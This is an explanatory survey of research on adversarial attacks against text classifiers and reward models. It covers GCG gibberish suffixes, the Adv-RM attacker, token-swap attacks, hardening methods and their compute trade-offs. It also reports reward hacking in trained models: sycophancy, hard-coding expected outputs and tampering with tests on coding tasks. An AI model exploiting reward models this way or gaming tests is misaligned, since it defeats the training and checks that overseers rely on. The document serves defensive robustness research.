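FAR AI tested the effect of size directly. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), tests ten classifiers built from the Pythia family of language models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and several from the newer Qwen2.5 family, with up to 14 billion. The Pythia models suit this comparison because they share a design and were pretrained on the same text. The version presented at the ICML conference in 2025 revises some conclusions of a July 2024 preview.

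Howe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on six binary classification tasks. The two standard tasks were detecting spam and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The two artificial tasks were checking whether two passwords match and picking the longer of two words. The remaining two, Helpful and Harmless, used the kind of preference data used to train reward models. In these, the classifier received two conversations with a chatbot and had to pick the one in which the chatbot was more helpful or more harmless. Helpful and Harmless were much harder than the other tasks, and no model reached 75% accuracy on either.

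The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens to the end of the text. It uses the classifier's gradients to list promising replacements for single tokens, tests a batch of them, keeps the best, and repeats. The resulting suffixes are gibberish. One, attached to an automated work email about a failed download, began "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched". The attack success rate is measured only on texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, so its existing errors don't count as successful attacks.

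Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on only some tasks. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the word-length task. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger size seemed to help on Harmless but not on spam.

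Chance explains part of this unevenness. For the preview, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models from slightly different points near the end of pretraining and with different random seeds. These differences could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly found that equally accurate reward models with different pretraining seeds often ranked different responses highest. In both cases, accuracy on ordinary data is a poor guide to how a model will behave when it is attacked or optimised against.

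### Size with adversarial training

Adversarial training gave much more consistent results. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current classifier, added 200 new attacked texts to a pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the clean data. They increased the attack from 8 to 64 GCG steps during training because a fixed attack soon stopped finding failures. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. With further rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size.

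Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute overall, because each round used more. The better choice of size depends on whether compute or examples are scarcer. GCG can produce new examples as long as there is compute to run it, so a smaller model makes more sense there. At Redwood, each example took a contractor many minutes and then needed a label, so a large model that learns more from each one would have been worth the extra compute.

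Both the attack and the adversarial training used little compute. On the spam task, an attack using 0.0001% of a model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. These language models needed adversarial training only for a brief final stage, whereas image classifiers are usually adversarially trained throughout, which can take up to nine times the compute of ordinary training. Accuracy on clean text mostly held steady or improved, while adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy by about eight points in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

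Ten gibberish tokens in a known place are probably an easier thing to defend against than small changes spread over a whole picture. A classifier can learn to ignore a strange ending without giving up anything useful. The tests on unfamiliar attacks fit this explanation:

- **Same place, different search.** Classifiers trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that builds a suffix of 25 tokens one at a time. This held at every size.
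- **Slightly different place.** When GCG put its tokens 90% of the way through the text, the large models kept most of their robustness. Small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving.
- **The beginning of the text.** No model of any size reliably resisted tokens placed there, although the researchers ran this more expensive test with only one random seed.

Howe and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on random suffixes protected only the larger models against GCG, and suggested that these had learned a general rule about suspicious endings. The 2025 version reversed this result, with random suffixes cutting GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75% but helping the large models little. The 2024 preview had covered models only up to about 1 billion parameters and used a much shorter GCG attack, which may explain the change. Either way, the claim that size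 makes defences carry over to new attacks has less support than it first seemed to, and the main evidence for it is now the test with tokens placed near the end.

### Attack against defence

Both sides can buy more compute, so Howe and colleagues asked who gains more from it. They measured how much compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate against models with different amounts of adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the relation is roughly a straight line, which means that

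attack compute needed ∝ (adversarial training compute)^s

where s is the slope of the line. With s = 1, doubling the defence would force the attacker to double as well. Every slope they measured was below 1, so the attacker had the advantage at every size. If s were 0.5, for example, doubling the defence would make the attacker spend only 41% more, and the defender would have to spend four times as much to double the attacker's costs. The slopes were worse still for attacks that the classifier had not met in training.

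Attacking larger models took more compute, though, for the same amount of defence compute. Howe and colleagues infer that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it. This is a long extrapolation from models of at most 12 billion parameters, and its clearest support comes from spam detection, an easy task. Some of their other results also suggest that size has a more modest effect, since large models that began more robust kept that advantage during adversarial training but did not widen it. However, GCG uses a lot of compute to generate training examples, and Howe and colleagues note that altering a model's internal activations instead of its input takes less and might shift the balance towards the defender.

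### Does this carry over to reward models?

Howe and colleagues argued in the preview that more robust models would help against reward hacking. The shared architecture and the two preference tasks give some reason to expect similar trends in reward models. But even on those tasks, the classifier sees both conversations at once, and the attacker adds tokens after the second. In RLHF, a reward model usually scores one response at a time, and the policy can change only the response it is writing.

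A policy would also rarely use this attack. Suppose the starting model gives each of ten gibberish tokens a probability of 1 in 50,000. A policy that learned to add those tokens every time would move about 108 nats from its starting point on each response. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty would subtract 10.8 points of reward, far more than the usual gap between a good response and a bad one. Redwood encouraged its contractors to write coherent English, so their attacks were closer to what a policy in training would produce. Adversarial training only doubled the time they needed to find a successful attack.

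Labels are a bigger difficulty for reward models. Howe and colleagues assume that the suffix never changes the right answer. The instructions for the password and word-length tasks ensure this by telling the model to ignore anything after the input, and for the other tasks the researchers checked a random sample by hand. A spam email is still spam with ten odd words at the end, but a good answer becomes slightly worse, so a reward model should lower its score a little. Deciding exactly how much requires a fresh judgement, and such judgements are less reliable on adversarial text. In Redwood's test data, two labellers disagreed about 0.4% of ordinary snippets and 10.2% of adversarial ones, even though the question was only whether someone got hurt.

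The injury filter was reliable mostly because its threshold rejected anything remotely doubtful. A reward model can't simply give every doubtful response the same low score, because RLHF needs those responses ranked too.

Finally, the attackers in both projects worked on a finished classifier, one text at a time, and carried nothing over from a success except the tricks that the contractors remembered. A policy does learn, because each update reinforces whatever scored well. If slopes below 1 also held for reward models, longer policy training would require a more than proportional increase in adversarial training. With the illustrative slope of 0.5, a developer who doubled the policy's optimisation would also have to pay for four times as much adversarial training of the reward model.

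## Adv-RM: training an attacker to find responses the reward model overrates

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Dario Amodei and five co-authors, proposed giving a reward function its own attacker well before anyone trained chatbots with RLHF. The paper observed that a learning system searches for flaws in its reward function while the reward function stays fixed. It suggested turning the reward function into a second agent that would look for situations that the first system rated highly and a person would rate poorly. It compared this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake pictures and another learns to detect them, and warned that the checking agent would have to be more powerful than the agent it checked. The paper listed this among ten brief ideas against reward hacking and did not test it.

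In April 2025, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA and the Georgia Institute of Technology published a working version called Adv-RM. It trains a language model to write responses that a reward model overrates, then adds those responses to the reward model's training data. The 2016 proposal relied on a person to grade what the attacker found. Bukharin and colleagues thought this would be too expensive and difficult, so they looked for a way to do without human grading.

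### A second reward model in place of a label

A response that an attacker writes from scratch can't inherit a label from an existing response, so someone has to read it to judge whether it is good or bad. The attacker's intent doesn't reliably indicate the label, since labellers often found no injury in stories that Redwood's contractors had written to contain one. Guessing the label can also do harm, because marking a good response as rejected teaches the reward model a new error.

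Adv-RM uses a second reward model to identify responses that the target (the reward model under attack) overrates. If the target gives a response a high score and the second model gives it a very low one, at least one of them must be wrong, and Adv-RM assumes it is the target.

Bukharin and colleagues tested this assumption using a gold reward model. They trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then compared their disagreement with the gold score. On ordinary responses from the starting model, disagreement was almost unrelated to quality (correlation −0.05). On the attacker's responses, where the two models disagreed much more, the correlation was −0.70, so larger disagreement usually meant a worse response. The team concluded that extreme disagreement is a usable sign of a bad response. Small disagreements are mostly noise, which is a reason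 to doubt ensemble methods that subtract disagreement from the reward throughout policy training.

This result is compatible with the suspicion of Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles are least trustworthy far from the training data. The Adv-RM attacker picks responses that the target model scores above average. When the two models disagree strongly about one of these, the second model has nearly always given it a low score, and the correlation shows that the low score was usually right. Responses that both models overrate produce little disagreement, so the attack doesn't select for them, and the experiment provides little evidence about them.

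### What the attacker learns to write

The attacker begins as an ordinary chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and learns by the same kind of reinforcement learning as a policy in RLHF. Only the reward differs. Bukharin and colleagues first considered rewarding disagreement alone, but two models can agree that a response is good and still disagree about how good. They therefore rescaled both models' scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and used this rule:

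attacker's reward = r_target − λ · r_second, if r_target > T

attacker's reward = r_target − a large penalty, otherwise

The threshold T is the average score the target gives the starting model's responses to the same prompt. The weight λ was around 10, so the second model's score counted far more than the target's.

Suppose one response scores 5 on the target and 1 on the second model, while another scores 0.5 and −3. The first has the larger gap (4 against 3.5), but both of its scores are above average. With λ = 10, the first gives the attacker a reward of 5 − 10 = −5, and the second gives 0.5 + 30 = 30.5. The attacker therefore learns to write responses that score very low on the second model and slightly above average on the target. Without the threshold, the attacker could also get a very large reward for text that both models score very low, even though neither model overrates it.

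Both the unequal weighting of the two reward models and the threshold mattered. In the gold-model experiment, the full method succeeded on 93% of training prompts under the strict rule, which requires an above-average score from the target and an extremely low one from the gold model. The rate fell to 16% with equal weights and to zero without the threshold.

Redwood's abandoned automated attacker also relied on disagreement between classifiers, but its reward did not depend on which classifier was wrong. Adv-RM looks specifically for responses that the target reward model scores higher than a second model does, although it can still mistake a good response for an overrated one when the second model underrates it.

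### From attacks to training data

One round of Adv-RM runs as follows:

1. Train an attacker against the current reward model, and save the responses it writes along the way.
2. Discard every response that the target scores below T. Also discard those whose weighted difference in scores is less than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. If the differences followed a normal distribution, only about 2.5% of ordinary responses would pass this second test.
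3. Pair each remaining attack with an ordinary response from the starting model. Mark the ordinary response as chosen and the attack as rejected. To avoid holding up weak text as a good example, use only ordinary responses that the target scores above average.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. Attack the new reward model and start again.

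The filter in step 2 improves the labels. Without it, the strict success rate in the gold-model experiment dropped from 93% to 73%.

In every pair, the old reward model scored the wrong response higher. If it gave the attack 2.0 and the ordinary response 0.5, its loss on the pair would be 1.70, compared with 0.20 for a pair it ranked correctly by the same margin. A thousand such pairs can therefore affect training more than their number suggests.

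### Attacks on reward models of up to 340 billion parameters

Bukharin and colleagues compared Adv-RM with simpler attacks on 128 prompts, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. Under the strict rule, Adv-RM succeeded on every prompt, while replacing words with synonyms, an attack developed for older text classifiers, never succeeded.

They also tested a policy trained against the reward model for three times as long as was optimal. As an attacker, it succeeded on only 1.3% of test prompts. Most of its responses were decent, with minor quirks such as excessive formatting. Adv-RM therefore trains the reward model on much worse responses than even this overtrained policy wrote. Whether this helps against milder, more common forms of reward hacking needs separate testing.

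They then attacked three publicly released reward models, using an 8-billion-parameter attacker for each. All three ranked near the top of RewardBench, a standard test of how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. These tests used the looser rule, which requires only that the judge reverse the target's ranking.

| Reward model | Parameters | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 | Success, Llama 405B | A weakness the attacker found |
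|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 | 27 billion | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Reward | 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | Nonsense in the middle of a long response |
| Nemotron-4-Reward | 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | Leaving out punctuation |

Four annotators judged about 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced them. They judged the over-trained policy successful only 18% to 24% of the time, so Adv-RM was clearly a much stronger attack. The samples are too small for finer comparisons. The standard errors on the 83% and 79% success rates are above five points, so the results do not show that the 340-billion-parameter model was harder to attack than the 70-billion one.

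The attack's success rate was 24% when a language model judged it, but 83% when people judged the same kind of attack. Bukharin and colleagues note that a language model acting as judge may be fooled as well. They also showed it each pair in both orders and counted a preference only if it stayed the same, so inconsistent judgments lower the success rate.

The choice of second model may also have affected these results. For the 27-billion and 340-billion targets, it was the 70-billion reward model, which NVIDIA built on Llama. Those attacks had to be rated bad by a Llama-based model, and Llama 405B agreed with that rating 99% and 82% of the time, respectively. When the Llama-based model was the target, Llama 405B agreed that the attacks were bad only 24% of the time. Blind spots shared across the Llama family would produce this pattern, but with only three targets it could be a coincidence.

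The reward models had different weaknesses. Attacks transferred only weakly to or from the Skywork model, and not at all between the two Nemotron models. The method guarantees that attacks on the 340-billion-parameter model fail on the 70-billion one, because the attacker was rewarded for responses that the 70-billion model scored badly. The other direction is more informative, because the attacker against the 70-billion model was trained with an unreleased NVIDIA reward model as the second model, and its attacks still failed against the 340-billion one. A developer would probably have to train a new attacker for each reward model.

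Annotators did not confirm about a fifth of the attacks on the 340-billion-parameter model, so perhaps the same share of training pairs made from them would have a wrong or doubtful label. In the gold-model experiment, the equivalent figure on training prompts was under 1%.

### Training policies against the hardened models

In the defence experiments, Bukharin and colleagues hardened only reward models with 8 billion parameters, and the policies they trained against them were the same size. They attacked the 340-billion-parameter model but did not retrain it, so nobody knows whether 1,000 examples would be enough to repair a model of that size.

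In the gold-model experiment, policies trained against the hardened reward model showed little reward hacking, and their responses grew only slightly longer. They matched or beat policies trained with ordinary reward models, two kinds of ensemble, or RRM, a method that adds comparisons with responses to unrelated prompts. But hardening raised the best gold score reached during training only slightly. Most of the benefit came later in the run, when policies trained on ordinary reward models were getting worse.

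A developer who could stop an ordinary run at the right moment would therefore gain little from Adv-RM. But that moment is hard to find, and a run that stays good for longer leaves more room for error in choosing when to stop.

The second experiment used human preference data. Policies trained with Adv-RM stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary reward model. RRM also performed well but was less stable, and the two methods can be combined. Llama 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and the 70-billion-parameter reward model judged the policies on 128 held-out prompts. Human annotators judged only the attacks, not the policies, which is a weakness because Llama 405B's judgments had differed so much from theirs.

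Hardening did not reduce ordinary accuracy. On RewardBench, the hardened model scored 83.99 and the ordinary one 83.29. The hardened model was about three points better on difficult chat comparisons and one point better on reasoning, but about one point worse on ordinary chat. The overall difference of 0.7 is small, and Bukharin and colleagues had also used RewardBench to choose which version of each model to keep. A developer could not tell from these scores alone that the hardened model supports much longer training.

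In the gold-model experiment, policies did best when the reward model was trained on about 1,000 adversarial examples, and adding more made the policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks are too similar to each other, so the reward model overfits to them. This is plausible because reinforcement learning tends to settle on whichever trick gets the most reward, so an attacker that finds that repeating the prompt works will keep doing it. In FAR AI's experiments, by contrast, text classifiers kept improving over many rounds of new attacks.

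Two rounds were enough to stop the attack from working, and further rounds brought little improvement. "No longer attackable" means only that this attack fails. A larger attacker, longer training or a different second model might still succeed, and the history of image defences gives good reason to try them. Adv-RM's attacker also relies on disagreement between the target and the second model, so it would find nothing if the target had no serious errors left, but also if both models now made the same ones. Later attacks don't rely on disagreement. The one in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) needs only the target's own score and is not restricted to natural language.

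### Three times the compute

With 8-billion-parameter models, ordinary RLHF took 224 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, with 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of Adv-RM adds 192 GPU-hours for an attacker and 32 for a new reward model, so two rounds bring the total to 672. Training the attackers accounts for more than half of that, because each one takes as many GPU-hours to train as the policy.

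The total does not seem to include the second reward model, which would add at least 32 hours if a developer had to train one. It also leaves out the search for settings such as the weight λ. Bukharin and colleagues think the added robustness justifies using three times the compute. Adversarial training of image classifiers against a 10-step attack multiplies compute by more than that, but it attacks the network at every training step, while Adv-RM's extra compute covers only two rounds of attack.

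### Failures that both reward models share

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM will miss a response if all the reward models overrate it. The attacker's reward even steers it away from these shared failures during training. If the target and the second model both give a bad response 4.0, then with λ = 10 the attacker earns 4 − 10 × 4 = −36. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warned in 2016 that some bad behaviour might fool several combined reward functions at once.

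How often this happens depends on how different the two models are. In the gold-model experiment, both started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of their training data. Eisenstein and colleagues had found such pairs too similar. When they used one reward model to select the highest-scoring of several responses, others built on the same pretrained model also overestimated that response, while those with separate pretraining rated it significantly lower. This difference persisted in larger models. Separate pretraining helps, but separately pretrained models also overrated the list-heavy answers and overlong summaries in that study.

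An outside test suggests that such failures limit Adv-RM in practice. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with several baselines, including Adv-RM. They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on tasks that invite familiar kinds of reward hacking. These included sycophancy, where a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees, and gaming a coding task by hard-coding the expected outputs or tampering with the tests. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

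| Measure | Before RLHF | Ordinary reward model | Ensemble | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 49.8% | 47.6% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 66.9 | 72.8 |
| Summary length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 219 | 198 |
| Coding tasks gamed | 3.8% | 56.9% | 40.6% | 36.4% |

Adv-RM prevented about 60% of the rise in sycophancy and 39% of the rise in gaming. It also kept more helpfulness than any other baseline. But it was only slightly better than a plain ensemble at reducing the bad behaviour, and more than a third of the coding tasks still ended in gaming.

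Beigi and colleagues think the two reward models share errors because they learn from data with the same biases, so flattery or length raises both scores and the models never disagree. The results fit this explanation, but Beigi and colleagues did not test whether a more independent second model would help. When they retrained a reward model on examples from their own attacker, which does not rely on a second reward model, sycophancy fell to 43.1% and gaming to 32.3%, with a small loss of helpfulness. Adv-RM had therefore missed some useful examples. Their own method did better still, though researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method carefully.

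They also argue that retraining a reward model is a one-time repair, which the policy eventually gets around. Bukharin and colleagues ran all their rounds before training the policy, and stopped when their own attacker failed. They could reply that their procedure allows more rounds, but they did not attack the reward model again once the policy had begun to exploit it.

### NVIDIA's later reward models

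NVIDIA is the company most likely to have adopted Adv-RM, since most of the team worked there. Its reports on the Nemotron 3 language models describe a different approach. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) replaces the usual Bradley–Terry reward model with a generative one, a language model that reasons about the responses in writing before it scores them. The report cites better generalisation and a lower risk of reward hacking. NVIDIA trained this reward model on human preferences and a synthetic safety set. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), it added newer human preference data and trained the reward model to follow written principles, starting from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model.

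*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model is smaller or less capable. Generative reward models helped, but substantial failures remained. NVIDIA then built a larger reward model from Ultra itself and trained it on more data. It also ran RLHF several times, checked the policy for weaknesses after each run, and collected data to address them. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) uses a variant of the Ultra reward model that NVIDIA trained to reason in fewer tokens.

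None of these accounts mentions Adv-RM. NVIDIA may have used some of the method's ideas internally without reporting it, but there is no public sign of this.

NVIDIA did use an automated attacker elsewhere in Ultra's training. To teach the model to resist malicious instructions hidden in documents, NVIDIA had one language model rewrite each instruction until another model obeyed it, and kept the successful attacks as training material. A simple program can tell whether such an attack worked by checking whether the model took the forbidden action, but no such program can check whether a chatbot's answer is worse than its score suggests.

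## Image-style perturbation training applied to reward models

The attacker in Adv-RM may write any response. In work presented at ICML in 2026, Tamber and colleagues at the University of Waterloo stayed closer to the method used on images and trained on small changes to existing text. They tested three kinds of model that score text: reward models, retrievers (which search a large collection for passages relevant to a query) and rerankers (which sort the passages a retriever finds). Most of the reward-model experiments used 3-billion-parameter models built from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained on two public sets of preference pairs, HelpSteer3 and Skywork.

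### Failure as a ranking error

Successful attacks are easier to identify on a reward model than on a chatbot, where the attacker has to decide which of an unlimited number of possible outputs count as harmful. The preference data already ranks each pair of responses, so the reward model has failed if it scores an edited version of the rejected response above the chosen one. Nobody has to define harm or grade the edited text.

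This test assumes that the edits never make the rejected response the better one, which is safe when they scramble letters but less so when they substitute plausible words. In one of the paper's examples, the rejected response explains in eight steps how to build a racial slur generator, and the chosen response refuses. The attacker could edit only the text from step 6 onwards. Random string edits and gradient-guided token swaps both made the rejected response outscore the refusal by turning this part into gibberish, after 4,295 and 371 edits respectively. Swaps proposed by a language model needed only 195 edits and left the ending fairly readable, with warnings that sharing such content is dangerous and that generating racist content is illegal. The first five steps still gave instructions, so the response should still have scored below the refusal, but a somewhat higher score than before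 was arguably correct. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that some of these swaps may be valid in context.

The main tests used 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, each with one chosen and three rejected responses. Prompts were first removed if any of the models already ranked a rejected response above the chosen one, so every failure came from the attack.

### The training methods

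The method closest to the image defence applies PGD to embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent tokens. Embeddings are continuous, so PGD can shift them as it shifts pixel values. Tamber and colleagues start with a random shift to the embeddings of every token in the prompt and both responses, then take a single PGD step, keeping the total shift within an ℓ2 ball of radius ε. They train on the sum of the ordinary loss and the loss on the shifted embeddings.

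Their other methods alter the text itself. String-edit training inserts, deletes or swaps characters, or duplicates, deletes or swaps words. Injection training adds an unrelated sentence. The third method, HotFlip, uses gradients to choose a replacement token. It estimates how much a swap would change the score r from the two tokens' embeddings, e_old and e_new:

estimated change in score = (e_new − e_old) · ∇r

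Here ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to the old token's embedding. For example, with two-dimensional embeddings, a gradient of (2, −1) and a difference between the tokens' embeddings of (0.3, −0.2) give an estimated score change of 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. One gradient calculation lets HotFlip rank every possible replacement without running the model on each one.

For these three methods, training makes a single alteration to each response and adds a squared hinge penalty to the loss:

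penalty = w · max(0, r(altered) − r(original))²

Suppose a response scores 1.0 and its altered copy scores 1.6. At w = 0.5, the medium setting for string edits and token swaps, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.18. If the altered copy scores 1.1, the penalty is 0.005, and if it scores 0.7, there is none. Training assumes only that the alteration didn't improve the response, so nobody has to decide how far a typo should lower a good answer's score.

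In paraphrase training, a language model rewords each response without changing its content, and the loss penalises any difference, in either direction, between the original's score and the paraphrase's score. This helped so little that Tamber and colleagues left it out of their combined method, which applies PGD to every training pair and also gives each response one randomly chosen alteration from the other three methods.

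They trained each method at three strengths by varying w or ε. The medium strength was the one that gave the lowest ordinary loss on held-out preference pairs.

### Results under attack

The table shows the attack success rate for each 3-billion-parameter reward model at medium strength, with the average number of edits in brackets. Masked-language-model swaps use a separate model to propose words that fit the surrounding text.

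| Training | String edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-language-model swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) |
| Embedding PGD | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) |
| String edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) |
| Injected sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) |
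| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) |

PGD lowered the attack success rates by only one to four points. The combined method lowered the first two by about 31 points but the third by only two. The third column is the best test of general robustness because none of the methods used masked-language-model swaps in training. An attacker using these swaps still beat the best-defended model 97% of the time, though it needed more edits.

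The paper's table describes its edit counts as averages over successful attacks, but the methods section counts each failed attack as 512 edits, the maximum. If the averages include failures, part of the apparent rise in effort comes from the higher failure rate. Without the failures, the average successful string-edit attack takes about 68 edits on the ordinary model and 135 on the combined one. The figures are about 73 and 141 for gradient-guided swaps, and about 45 and 70 for masked-language-model swaps. By this estimate, combined training roughly doubled the edits needed for a successful string-edit or gradient-guided attack.

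Comparing every method at medium strength makes the combination look better than it would against stronger single methods. With the penalty weight raised from 0.5 to 16, training on gradient-guided swaps alone cut the three success rates to 30.3%, 42.0% and 89.7%, all lower than the combined method's. The combined model kept a clear advantage only on injected sentences, which raised its score 0.03% of the time, compared with 1.04% for the model trained on stronger swaps and 2.33% for the ordinary model.

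Ordinary preference data may improve robustness too. Tamber and colleagues also attacked three models from Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs with no known adversarial training. Against the 3-billion-parameter version, which was built from the same Llama model as theirs, the attacks succeeded 57.3%, 68.3% and 89.7% of the time. It was about as robust as their combined model against gradient-guided swaps and more robust against the other two attacks, though the comparison is rough because the two tests may have used different prompts. The 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions were easier to fool, with attack success rates of 84% to 95%, so size alone does not explain the 3-billion-parameter version's advantage.

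### How large an attack budget is fair

Tamber and colleagues argue that high attack success rates after adversarial training don't mean the training failed, because they deliberately gave the attacker a large budget. To show how much the budget matters, they used string edits to attack two retrievers, one with ordinary training and one with strong string-edit training.

| Attack budget | Ordinary retriever | Hardened retriever |
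|---|---|---|
| 64 candidates per step, 128 steps | 72.2% | 9.3% |
| 256 candidates per step, 512 steps | 99.7% | 78.0% |

Under the smaller attack, the defence seems to stop nearly nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Most of them succeed again when the attack is allowed 16 times as many candidates. Tamber and colleagues ran this comparison only on retrievers, but there is little reason to expect reward models to behave differently.

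The case for limiting the attacker comes from work on text classifiers. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared eleven defences against attacks that replace words with synonyms. They limited how many times an attacker could query the classifier and what share of words it could change, which was 10% for film reviews and 30% for news items. In their view, an attacker allowed to change nearly every word does not preserve the meaning of the text, and almost no classifier can withstand unlimited queries.

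The first objection is weaker for reward models, because a rejected response that an attacker has turned into gibberish should still lose to a good one, however many words have changed. The second matters more for predicting what happens in RLHF. In the Waterloo study's RLHF runs, the policy wrote four responses per prompt, or roughly 330,000 per run, while a single attack could try about 131,000 versions of one response. The policy therefore searches far less than the attack on any one prompt, although it carries what it learns over to other prompts.

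A large attack budget is a good way to compare two defences, provided the edit counts appear alongside the success rates. But the 97% success rate for masked-language-model swaps is weak evidence of how often a policy would find such an error.

### Robustness to other kinds of attack

Because a policy can switch to other tricks, Tamber and colleagues also measured whether training against one kind of attack helps against others. They used Spearman correlations between training strength and robustness, where 1 means robustness rose with every increase in strength and 0 means there was no consistent trend. The table gives their results for reward models, with signs arranged so that a positive value always means robustness tended to rise with training strength.

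| Attack | PGD training | String-edit training | Swap training | Injection training | Paraphrase training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String edits | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Masked-language-model swaps | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Injected sentences | −0.07 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

Training on string edits protected against token swaps almost as well as training on the swaps themselves, and vice versa. Both kinds of training protected less well against injected sentences. Injection training helped against all four attacks and did better than PGD on each. The correlations measure only how consistent the trend is, so a high correlation can accompany a small gain, as it does for masked-language-model swaps.

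For rerankers, by contrast, stronger injection training slightly weakened the defence against string edits (−0.20), and stronger string-edit training made injected sentences more effective (−0.32). Three kinds of model with similar designs and training objectives therefore differed in which defences carried over, so we can't assume that a result from search models holds for reward models.

Injected sentences rarely fooled even the ordinary reward model, so this is the least urgent of the four weaknesses. But random sentences are a weak substitute for those a policy would add, since it would learn which ones the reward model overrates. The tests did not cover an attacker that searches for such sentences.

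### Why PGD did so little

PGD is the standard attack in image defences, and its weak results here may partly reflect a difference between images and text. *PerturbScore* (2023) points out that a defender can add a small change directly to an image, but in text can add one only to the embeddings. Changing a pixel value from 120 to 121 still gives a valid image. By contrast, *MixAT* (2025), a study of chatbot defences, notes that shifted embeddings generally match no real token. A text attacker has to switch to another token, whose embedding may lie well outside the region that PGD training covers.

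*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) found that embedding shifts could change a model's representations substantially while the nearest token stayed the same. In the other direction, *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) found that converting an adversarial embedding into real tokens often moved it too far for the attack to keep working.

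The Waterloo version was also very mild. At medium strength, it took a single gradient step with an ε of 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012, for reward models. The strongest setting that Tamber and colleagues tried on reward models was about 0.0005. FreeLB, an established method for training language models on shifted embeddings, takes three steps with an ε of 0.15 to 0.6, according to *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026). That is over a thousand times the medium-strength ε, though the ratio is only a rough guide because embeddings differ in scale between models.

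They chose ε partly by how well the reward model did on ordinary preference pairs, and the best value for those pairs may not be the best for robustness. Their retrievers used larger values and give some evidence that a bigger shift helps. Raising ε from 2⁻⁸ to 2⁻⁶ increased the average number of string edits from 80 to 124, while the ordinary loss rose slightly above the undefended retriever's.

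Li and colleagues had already seen PGD do poorly on text. Under TextFooler, a synonym attack, their news classifier had 19.1% accuracy with ordinary training, 24.8% with PGD on embeddings and 38.6% after training on attacked texts. They found a likely remedy by extending FreeLB with more search steps and a larger allowed shift. This version beat every other defence they tested. Its accuracy under TextFooler was 13.6 points above the previous best, and accuracy on unaltered news items also rose slightly. Nobody seems to have tried the same changes on reward models.

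*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves, for a simplified transformer doing linear regression, that training on larger embedding shifts gives a better bound on robustness to changes in the input. That model is very different from a reward model, so the result also supports trying a larger ε but doesn't predict how much it would help.

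The choice of loss may also have limited PGD's results. PGD training uses the ordinary ranking loss, which is close to zero for a pair with a large score gap. If an attack shrinks a gap from 3.0 to 2.4, the ranking loss rises by only 0.04. If an edit raises one response's score by the same 0.6, the hinge penalty is 0.18 at w = 0.5. The hinge methods therefore penalise errors on easy pairs more heavily, and the tests used only pairs that every model initially ranked correctly. Tamber and colleagues did not try PGD with a hinge penalty, so they could not separate the effect of the loss from that of the embedding shift.

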